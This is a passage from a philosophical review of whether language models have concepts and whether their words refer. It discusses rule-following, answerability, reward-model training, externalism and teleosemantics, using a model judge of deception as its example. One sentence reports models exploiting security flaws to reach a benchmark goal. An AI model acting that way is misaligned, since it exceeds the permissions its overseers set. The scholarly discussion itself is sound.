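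Researchers could rule out this rival by testing longer transcripts, or perhaps by studying the model's parameters. That would not solve Kripke's problem, which is about what makes an answer correct as well as how to predict it. Some people tend to forget to carry when they add long numbers. If their dispositions determined which rule they were following, their wrong answers would be correct applications of a different rule. Similarly, a model's parameters might lead it to call every long transcript that contains a falsehood deceptive. The parameters would explain the verdicts, but we could not tell from them whether the model was misapplying *deception* or correctly applying a different concept.

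The speaker also cannot solve the problem by consulting a written rule, since applying that rule would require another rule, and so on without end. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, uses this regress to argue that a computer's internal instructions cannot make it a follower of rules. Brandom avoids the regress by locating norms in how participants in a practice treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect before anyone writes a rule down.

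It isn't clear that this works, because a community has made only finitely many corrections, and those also fit more than one rule. Jaakko Reinikainen argued at the Zürich conference that Brandom's main argument for implicit norms does not defeat a sceptic about norms. In any case, quus is as much a problem for people as for models, so a critic who thinks that only people follow rules has to find something else that people have and models lack.

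### The argument from answerability

Critics of language models usually say that the missing thing is answerability. Their argument goes as follows.

1. Using a concept requires undertaking commitments.
2. Undertaking commitments requires being answerable for them and treating others as answerable for theirs.
3. Language models are not answerable and do not treat others as answerable.
4. So language models do not use concepts.

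Bahareh Izadi gave a version of this argument at Zürich. "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" gives another, which Sambrotta (2026) summarizes and defends in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. According to Sambrotta, the article concedes that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but calls these "simulations of assertion" because nothing in the system undertakes a commitment. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that in exchanges between people and models, only people enforce standards of correctness and bear the responsibility, and that a model's output has no standing until someone takes it up. Fenoglio thinks this would also hold for more capable models.

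### Concepts without commitments

Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, denies that only creatures who give and ask for reasons can have thoughts with content. Expert hunters, for example, are often very bad at explaining what they are doing. Griffin accepts that giving and asking for reasons is enough for content but sees no good argument that it is necessary, and accuses Brandom of treating the requirements for ascribing a state as requirements for being in it.

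Griffin also describes an experiment in which researchers trained some honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced at the hive to report the food, no others set out to look for it. After the researchers towed the platform to the far shore, the dancers recruited plenty of bees. Perhaps the other bees had understood the report of food in the lake and didn't believe it, which would be a kind of scorekeeping without language, but Griffin doesn't rely on that interpretation.

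If a dog can think about a rabbit without answering to anyone, then a model's answering to nobody is not enough to show that it has no concepts. Animal examples like this don't show that models do have concepts, though, because animals perceive things and act on what they believe.

Ryan Simonelli defends models more directly in a 2026 article that began as a talk in Zürich. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness that animals have, from sapience, the ability to understand concepts. Simonelli argues that training on language alone is enough to master inferences, so models can be sapient without being sentient. Izadi and Sambrotta would object that knowing which moves are correct is different from making a move and being bound by it.

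### Is it enough that others keep score?

Brandom holds that commitments exist only because people attribute them to one another. Still, a model doesn't undertake a commitment merely because the people around it treat it as having done so. People also judge a thermometer's readings correct or incorrect, and they stop relying on one that reads five degrees too high, but the thermometer doesn't have the concept *temperature*.

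Ulf Hlobil, who wrote a recent book on logic with Brandom, requires much more than assessment by others. In *Intrinsic Responsibility for Rule-Following*, he observes that following a rule seems to require a special kind of responsibility for one's own acts, which is hard to reconcile with other plausible ideas about what rule-following can involve. At the Zürich conference, he argued that an AI system could really follow norms only if its own nature determined what was good or bad for it. One of his reasons was that AI is not subject to punishment. Sambrotta had similarly argued in 2023 that people can't hold a machine responsible if it can't appreciate punishment or reward as such.

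Some penalties work even if they don't hurt, though. When people catch a witness lying, they stop believing the witness, which protects them whether or not the witness minds. The operators of a model judge can likewise ignore its verdicts or require a second opinion. Hlobil could reply that this treats the model like the faulty thermometer. A defender of models would then have to show that a model responds to criticism in a way that a thermometer does not.

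### Correction in training

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) makes the most detailed case for applying Brandom's theory to language models. Sellars held that "this is an apple, so it is a fruit" is a good inference without a hidden premise about all apples. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models learn such inferences directly from text, since nobody programs the rules of logic into them. They answer Fodor and Lepore's objection about brown cows by arguing that a model learns "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way. They therefore don't expect its meanings to compose neatly, and Brandom doesn't expect that of human languages either.

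For the norms, they turn to training on human preferences. Developers first train a reward model, the network that predicts which answers people will prefer, by minimizing

L(θ) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))].

Here r is the score that the reward model, with parameters θ, gives to an answer to prompt x. People preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. E is the average over all the comparisons. The loss is about 0.69 if the two answers get equal scores and about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher. Arai and Tsugawa regard negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense and conclude that human preferences, through the reward model, establish which of the language model's sentences are correct.

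But raters can prefer a wrong answer, such as a confident false accusation of deception over a hesitant correct verdict. The accusation then gets the higher score even though it is false. Arai and Tsugawa accept a consensus theory of truth, while Brandom insists that a whole community can be mistaken. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge that it is an open question whether models really use concepts in reasoning.

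Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that training with rewards brings language models into some norm-governed practices. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it. In 2025, Gubelmann argued at the Zürich conference that software might be unable to take part in these practices at all, because participants must be able to set their own goals and sometimes violate them.

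Sambrotta's commentary also claims that even after such feedback, models respond only to statistical norms about which words occur together. This is hard to believe, because an automatic checker that rewards correct proofs rewards validity, however the proofs are worded, even though the training algorithm is statistical. The commentary's comparison with children is more persuasive. A parent who corrects a child treats the child as having claimed something and expects the child to learn to answer back. In the formula above, a rater's judgement is only a preference for one answer over another, and the model has no chance to dispute it.

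### Retraction and memory

A model can dispute a correction during a conversation. Eppler and Heil consider the objection that language models keep no score, because their parameters don't change during a conversation. They also note that the context window, the text a model can use as it answers, preserves the dialogue. That seems to be enough for the exchange about the garages, where the model needs access to what it said and why. People often rely on minutes or a transcript for the same purpose.

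Whether models use this record well is an empirical question. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, took a short answer from a Claude Sonnet model on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated it as a set of commitments. Muhammad then pushed the discussion towards morally loaded terms and stipulated a research finding that conflicted with one of the model's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. This is one answer from one model, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

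A better test would compare good challenges with bad ones. The auditor could tell the model in one conversation that the log arrived after the report, and in another that the author is well liked at the company. If the model withdraws its accusation both times, it is yielding to pressure rather than responding to reasons.

Agents with lasting memory can go further. Suppose an agent learns in June that its March verdict on the garages was wrong. It withdraws the verdict, finds two later reports based on it, and corrects them. This is much of what people would expect of a human auditor. Fenoglio argues that it would still not be enough, because undertaking a commitment depends on one's position in a practice. A participant must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences of losing an entitlement. On this view, neither a model's behaviour nor its accurate reports about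 its own internal states can establish that. Fenoglio's example is an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models exploited a series of security flaws to reach a benchmark goal. People had set the goal and the permissions, and human institutions answered for what happened.

Models can also challenge people. In Allen's system, a language model looks for conflicts among a human expert's claims, and the expert has to retract or refine a claim or contest the conflict. That looks like holding someone to account, although the expert decides which conflicts are real. Allen gives the expert this authority because the model can be wrong. An institution could give a model more authority, for instance by letting its objections stand until a panel overruled them.

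Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position. If they could, two identical copies of a model might differ in whether they had the concept *deception*, because a regulator had given only one of them a recognized role, with a record to defend and powers to lose. An inferentialist could accept this, since two identical pieces of paper can differ in whether they are money. But the copies would give the same verdicts on the same reports, so we shouldn't expect a model's verdicts to be less accurate just because it lacks the concept in this sense.

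## Reference inherited from human speakers

A model could draw the right inferences from "deception", and retract its claims when it should, without the word referring to anything outside the text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think this reference is missing in any system that learns from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill were answering their octopus thought experiment, which comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020).

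### The octopus argument

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks B to build one, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote similar replies. But it could not build the catapult, because it would not know which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not send a useful reply.

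The argument behind the story depends on a definition. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

which pairs each expression e in E with the communicative intents i in I that people use it to convey. An intent is usually about something outside language, such as a coconut. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. A body of text contains only the expressions, so a learner that sees nothing else has no evidence about which intents go with them.

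The bear is the weakest part of the story. Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice about bears, because people have written a lot about bears and sticks. But the advice is also text, so Bender and Koller could still ask what connects the model's word "bear" to bears.

### Speakers who know very little

Bender and Koller assume that a word's connection to what it refers to must depend on something the learner has perceived or found out. Externalists about reference deny this even for people. They hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history.

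Saul Kripke argued for this view about names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved arithmetic incomplete. If he had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt, people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, even though the one thing they believe about him would be true only of Schmidt. Kripke's explanation is that someone gave the name to a baby, other people picked it up, and a chain of such borrowings leads to today's speakers.

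Hilary Putnam made a similar case for substances in 1975. He imagined a Twin Earth that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that speakers had used it for.

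Putnam also discussed people who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so the speaker's word "beech" must refer to beeches. A few people learn to identify beeches, and everyone else defers to them, using the word with whatever reference the experts give it. Putnam called this a division of linguistic labour.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in 1979. In his example, a patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that it has affected the patient's wrists and fingers for years. The patient tells a doctor that the arthritis has spread to the thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else the trouble might be. Burge concludes that the patient had the concept *arthritis* all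 along, because the mistaken belief was about arthritis.

Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and personal history, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including this one. There the patient's belief is true, and it is about a different kind of disease. Nothing inside the patient differs between the two cases, so what the patient thinks must depend partly on how other people use the word, a view called social externalism.

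### Ants, Luke and a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use these ideas to answer the argument that form alone cannot yield reference. They start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. He had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read that sentence in a very short and mistaken article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. His use of "Peano", unlike the ants' tracks, has a history that leads back through the article and earlier writers to Peano.

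Suppose developers train a model on the same article and it produces the same sentence. The sceptic compares the model to the ants, because it has received only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that its inputs are "forms with particular histories of referential use". Luke cannot inspect the name's history either, and he is wrong about what the name refers to. If the history still gives his word a reference, it may do the same for the model's word.

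A model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano only if the model has joined the speech community whose use of the name traces back to him. Perhaps members must draw some of the usual inferences, as people who cannot recognize an elm still infer that an elm is a tree. This requirement should not exclude models, which are good at learning how words relate to one another. Perhaps members must also intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against demanding more of models than of children. Patrick Butlin earlier argued that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such.

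Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and turns his brainwaves into replies. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy is referring to Peano, so contact through text alone seems to be enough for reference. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out of the chamber, so the example doesn't help us decide whether a model has intentions.

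### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke thought a speaker who receives a name through a causal chain must also "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, a causal chain runs from the emperor to your use of the name, but you are not referring to the emperor.

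Ostertag also argues that history alone cannot explain reference even for people. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite what made the difference. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis. If John had untreated syphilis and his friends did not, that explains why he developed paresis and they did not. Similarly, the history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because only H2O played a part in that history. But the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Whenever people have used the word in the presence of H2O, oxygen has been present too, so any causal chain that leads back to one leads back to the other.

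An externalist might add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water". Ostertag replies that chemists use the word in several ways. They call impure drinking water "water", and in the laboratory the word may cover different mixtures of isotopes in different experiments. Something has to determine which of these uses ordinary speakers defer to, and it is hard to see what could do so without the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was supposed to replace.

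This problem is mainly about how "water" acquired its reference. Whatever the solution, the word does refer to H2O when people use it, and a model that borrows their word does not have to solve the problem again. Luke likewise needs no theory of how "Peano" came to name a whole man and not just his face. Ostertag could reply that something must still make the model's word a continuation of human use, and that for Kripke this was an intention. Much therefore depends on whether models can have such intentions. Ostertag accepts that if they can, or if reference does not require deference, no barrier of principle remains.

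### The internalist reply

In *On the referential capacity of language models* (circulated in 2024, published in 2026), Baggio and Murphy reject externalism itself. As internalists, they explain meaning by structures in speakers' minds. They object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for natural kinds. They argue that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts that people use to organize their experience, not to an object or substance. Words such as "here" and "us" raise a different problem, because a model has no obvious location and belongs to no obvious group.

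Baggio and Murphy think even simple descriptions depend on the mind. Suppose John and James are hunting each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. Both sentences seem to describe one event, but no event can be both skilful and unskilful. Baggio and Murphy conclude that the contrast comes from how people think about the event. They also agree with the philosopher P. F. Strawson that people, not words, refer. On their view, we take Luke's message to be about Peano because of our own knowledge and our guess about what Luke intended. They argue that neither models nor their words refer, because models lack intentions and the mental structures that connect language to the world.

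Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's false statements false, so they propose that a model's text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. On this view, an AI-written summary of physics papers can be about electrons, and wrong about them, even though the model cannot refer to electrons.

Someone who only wants to know whether the summary is true can treat this as nearly the same as reference. The difference matters more when we ask whether the model has the concept *electron*, because a text can be about electrons in this sense even if nothing in the model represents them.

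Externalists can answer the objection about "democracy" and "love". Burge also made his argument with *contract* and *sofa*, which are not natural kinds, and in those versions other people's use of the word fixes its reference. Koch applies Kripke's theory to language models in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green reports that Koch extends the theory to social kinds, though Green considers the strategy needlessly controversial.

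Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think the model's fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because nobody ever used those trails to refer to anything.

### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

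In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" meant. Intentions also determine who is wearing whose glasses in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses". More generally, they argue that the same marks could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker must somehow latch on to the conventions of one of them.

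The intentions need not be conscious or sophisticated. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept causes her sentence, she intends to talk about the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have even such implicit intentions, for several reasons. "Bat" receives the same numerical code and the same vector whichever kind of bat a text is about. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens. A transformer also performs the same kinds of operations whether its numbers encode sentences, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. Following the rules for "and" is not enough either, because an electrical AND gate has the same structure and expresses no thoughts.

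On this view, people find a model's output meaningful because they treat it as if a competent speaker had produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning and agree that it is useful. If you ask which mammals can fly and the model answers "a bat", you will learn more by taking "bat" to refer to the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about the word "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network, before the layers revise it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Andy Coenen and colleagues, who found that in BERT, an earlier language model, the revised vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and one of these states can cause its output. That is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They could reply that a state distinguishing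 two patterns of words is not yet a concept of an animal. But they would then need a theory of what gives internal states their content, which the facts about token codes do not provide.

Their other reasons would count against people too. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but people have beliefs about many other things. Neurons that process sight and neurons that process sound use the same kinds of electrical signals, and the signals reaching a single neuron don't identify which sense they came from.

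### Photocopies and coined names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a machine with no intentions could produce words that refer to things. When a photocopier copies a page of a biography, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to Shakespeare because the biographer's word did. They call this derivative reference.

Models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by accident. A modern model does not combine words by accident. It writes mostly intelligible text because its training text is intelligible, and it would write gibberish if trained on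 gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that because of this sensitivity to the training text, even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from that text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistics. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. The example shows that a model's words could change their reference while nothing inside the model changed. Externalists should expect this, since the same is true of people on Earth and Twin Earth. But the example doesn't show that models are insensitive to intelligibility, because English* speakers can understand both the texts and the model's outputs.

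Names that a model coins itself are a harder problem for derivative reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. In a second version of the task, the model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and describes them. No earlier writer can have referred to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

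Lederman and Mahowald consider whether someone else's intentions could give such a name its reference.

| Whose intentions? | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
| --- | --- |
| People who gave feedback in training | Models without such feedback also write meaningful text, and could probably coin names as well. |
| The developers | One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text were meaningful. |
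| The user | A program that generates random prompts might produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer. |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be a word. |

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends an account based on the intentions of a model's designers. Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising of the four, but they note that the problem would not arise if models had their own intentions.

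Lederman and Mahowald show how this could be true using interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation makes accurate predictions about many situations and makes them easily. It doesn't help to say that an apple falls because it wants to, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. But if we suppose that a model believes that Lu is a professor of French history, we can easily predict that it will say Lu reads French, which would be far harder to work out from the model's parameters. They conclude that coined names are some evidence that models have intentions, but they also have some sympathy for the simpler answer that the coined names do not refer.

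The Starlight text does not show whether the name already stood for Robespierre when the model first wrote it. An experimenter could test this by stopping the text after the sentence about the 18th century and having the model continue it 100 times. If nearly every continuation described Robespierre, that would be evidence that the name already stood for him. If many described Danton or Marie Antoinette, the name probably stood for nobody at that point, and at best came to refer to whoever fitted the later description.

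### From a word that refers to a concept

A photocopier can print a word that refers to Shakespeare, but it does not have the concept *Shakespeare*. Lederman and Mahowald therefore distinguish between words that refer and agents that refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen defend only the claim that language models' words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière add in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system can have internal states with content without understanding language.

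Burge's patient suggests what else a model would need. The patient has beliefs and uses the word "arthritis" to express them, knows that arthritis is a painful disease, and accepts the doctor's correction. Burge thought there were limits to how much a speaker could get wrong. If someone thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink and reports having had one for breakfast, we should not conclude that they believe they drank an ape. A social externalist could therefore say that a model has the concept *arthritis* if it meets four conditions:

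- Its word "arthritis" comes from human use of the word.
- It has beliefs, or states enough like them, and uses the word to express them.
- It knows roughly what kind of thing arthritis is.
- It treats competent speakers' use as the standard for its own.

Current models clearly meet the knowledge condition, and most know far more about arthritis than the patient does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that models meet the belief condition. Researchers could test for deference by correcting a model's use of a word, sometimes by citing a rheumatology textbook and sometimes by having a user insist without giving evidence. A model that defers as the patient does should give much more weight to the textbook.

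Meeting these conditions takes very little competence. A person who cannot tell elms from beeches can still have both concepts, but that person could not reliably survey a forest for either tree. Similarly, even if a model has the concept *deception* in this way, its judgments about deception may be unreliable.

Inherited reference helps explain why a bad verdict is wrong. The model judge calls every long transcript deceptive if it contains a falsehood. If its word "deceptive" has the same reference as ours, these verdicts are mistakes about deception rather than correct applications of some other concept. Asking what determines the reference of our own word raises Kripke's problem about plus and quus again.

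### Whose use of "deception" counts?

We can defer to botanists about elms and to doctors about arthritis, but it is unclear who the experts on deception are. Philosophers disagree about whether the seller's honest mistake counts as deception. In American consumer law, a company's claim can be deceptive even if the company believed it, because the test is whether the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers. Biologists call a moth's camouflage deceptive without supposing that the moth intends anything. Ordinary speakers do not seem to defer to any of these groups when they complain of deception.

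Deception has no hidden nature, so science cannot settle disputed cases of it the way chemistry can for water. Perhaps all competent speakers count as experts on deception. If so, the word's reference is clear where they agree and may be unsettled where they disagree.

A language model is trained on text by philosophers, lawyers, biologists and car buyers, which includes all these uses of the word. In an earlier version of their article, Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model may belong to many speech communities and that this might make the reference of its words quite indeterminate. They add that the same is probably true of people to a lesser extent. All these groups would agree that a seller deceives a buyer who believes his lie about the brakes, so a model's answer is wrong if it contradicts this. If a model's answer is that the seller who trusted the garage deceived the buyer,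 it is right by Chisholm and Feehan's definition but wrong by the traditional one. Unless something ties the model's word to one of these uses, there may be no fact about whether that answer is correct.

Users can avoid much of this uncertainty by telling a model judge whose definition to follow. They should then check that it does. Replacing the traditional definition with Chisholm and Feehan's should change the verdict on the honest mistake but not the verdict on the plain lie.

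## Reference through causes, functions and structure

Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of the name's history, regardless of what happens in Luke's head. A model's words may refer in the same way. But thinkers use concepts to think, so it also matters whether anything inside a model, such as a pattern of activations, refers to water or deception, and what would make it do so.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neural networks face a similar problem. Linking a model's representation of dogs to related words, pictures or database entries doesn't solve it, because we can still ask what connects those things to dogs. Philosophers have tried to explain this connection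 through causes, functions and structure.

### Covariation and the problem of error

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Fred Dretske based a theory of representation on this relation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give his definition: a state s carries the information that p if and only if, under suitable background conditions,

P(p | s) = 1.

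Other philosophers require only that s make p more probable.

Suppose a model judge reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. A pattern of activations appears for 80 of the deceptive transcripts and 45 of the others. When the pattern appears, the probability of deception rises from 0.1 to 0.64 (80/125). The pattern therefore carries information about deception in the weaker sense but not in Dretske's.

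Suppose that all 45 of the other transcripts contain honest mistakes. Then whenever the pattern appears, someone in the transcript has either deceived or made an honest mistake, and the pattern carries that information in Dretske's sense. If representing is just carrying information, the pattern correctly represents this wider category, and we cannot say, as we would like to, that the model confused honest mistakes with deception. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

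Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about when the subject finished learning to use it. After that, other things can trigger it by mistake. The solution requires the state to be perfectly reliable by the time learning ends, and a model's states rarely are.

Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution. Zebras trigger the concept *zebra*, but painted mules can too. Fodor held that the concept refers to zebras, since the mules trigger it only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if the mules didn't. Similarly, the judge's pattern would refer to deception if honest mistakes triggered it only because deception did.

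Fodor's test seems to give the wrong answer for a model trained on text, because it suggests that the model's "water" state refers to the word rather than to water. Water affects the model only through what people write. If people had used the word "water" for petrol, the word would still have triggered the same state, but water would not have. Vision raises the same worry, since a zebra triggers the concept *zebra* only through patterns of light. A defender of Fodor can reply that zebras do so through countless different patterns, so the concept doesn't depend on any one of them. The same may be true of models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. A state like that does not stand for any single word, although it might still stand for a large family of texts.

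Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that learning about the world indirectly, through text, itself prevents a model from representing it. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both.

### Functions and error

Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function even when a heart fails to do it. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they fail to perform that function and so misrepresent.

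Coelho Mollo and Millière think most current theories of representation combine causes and functions. On these theories, a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, selection or learning favoured the state because it carries that information, and the system uses the information.

It isn't always clear what a state's function is. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it helped their ancestors catch flies. According to Karen Neander, the state represents small, dark, moving objects. But one could also argue that it represents food, since a toad gains nothing by snapping at a moving speck it can't eat. The same question comes up when people reward a model for accurate answers.

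### Butlin on text predictors and medical chatbots

Patrick Butlin used a theory of this kind in 2021 to argue that chatbots could have our concepts but that pure language models such as GPT-3 could not. On this view, the parts of a system get their functions from the purpose of the whole system, so its states are likely to represent the information it needs to serve that purpose.

A medical chatbot's job is to find out what is wrong with a user and recommend what to do. The best way to do this is to keep a record of the user's condition, for example that the user has a red patch on the calf and lives in the tropics. If the record is accurate, the chatbot will tend to give good advice. So although the chatbot receives only text, it can have states whose function is to carry information about skin and rashes. Deferring to human speakers then helps its concepts match ours.

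GPT-3's task is to continue a text in a probable way, which seems to require information only about words. It could answer many trivia questions, but Butlin did not think this showed that it represented the facts. It might name Richard I as the king before John because it represented that sentences such as "John succeeded Richard I" are common. That would also explain why it could be expected to repeat common misconceptions.

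Someone could still use GPT-3 to diagnose a rash. Butlin replied that using a thing for a new purpose doesn't change what its parts represent. A screwdriver's shape is for turning screws, even if its owner only uses it to open tins of paint. Similarly, training shaped GPT-3's internal states for predicting text, whatever people later used it for.

The argument about misconceptions is weak, because people who believe a common misconception are still thinking about the world. A more general difficulty is that a system whose only job is to predict tomorrow's weather reports would benefit from representing the weather. Although its job concerns text, some of its parts could help by carrying information about rain.

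### Functions that training creates

Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it may perform by doing so. They argue that pretraining alone can sometimes give a model's states functions that concern the world. A single situation can be described in many ways, so a network that represents the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes every description.

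Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed what the activations encoded about the board, the model's predictions changed to match.

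Othello is a special case, though, because the list of moves determines the position on the board. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a complicated property of the list, and we can't tell from successful prediction which of the two training selected it for. A seller's description of a car doesn't determine whether the brakes are sound, because the seller can write the same sentence either way. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to produce worldly functions only in limited domains.

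They are more confident about fine-tuning on human preferences, which comes later in training. If raters prefer the more accurate answers, this training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true usually depends on the world. So these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and they fail to perform that function when the model hallucinates.

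Raters who compare a model's answers choose the ones they believe are accurate. Suppose they are right in 950 of 1,000 comparisons. A state that tracks their beliefs would lead to reward in all 1,000 cases, but a state that tracks the truth would do so in only 950, so training should favour the first if both are available. A similar problem arises for the toad, whose visual state might represent food or only small, dark, moving things.

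Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and not what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters, since many simple animals have internal states with content. In a 2026 blog post, they add that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

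### Models trained on tasks

Most current models are no longer pure text predictors in Butlin's sense, because developers also train them on tasks. When a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests, the reward depends on what happens when a computer runs the program, regardless of what anyone believes about it. If this training selects an internal state because it keeps track of files and errors, that state is a better candidate for referring to things in the world than one selected because it helps the model please raters. Robots provide even clearer cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement and so favours states that help the robot act successfully.

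They also argue that access to images or a body is not enough without the right kind of training. The model CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and they doubt that this gave its states any function beyond matching them.

A model's states can have the function of tracking some subjects but not others. For example, a model that learned to write working code may have states whose function is to track files but none whose function is to track deception. Suppose developers train a judge on interviews in which they told half the speakers to lie, and reward it for identifying the liars. Its states can acquire the function of tracking lies. If the developers instead reward it for agreeing with raters who guess from the transcripts, its states may acquire only the function of tracking what looks deceptive to raters. The two judges might agree on most interviews but differ on honest speakers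 who sound evasive.

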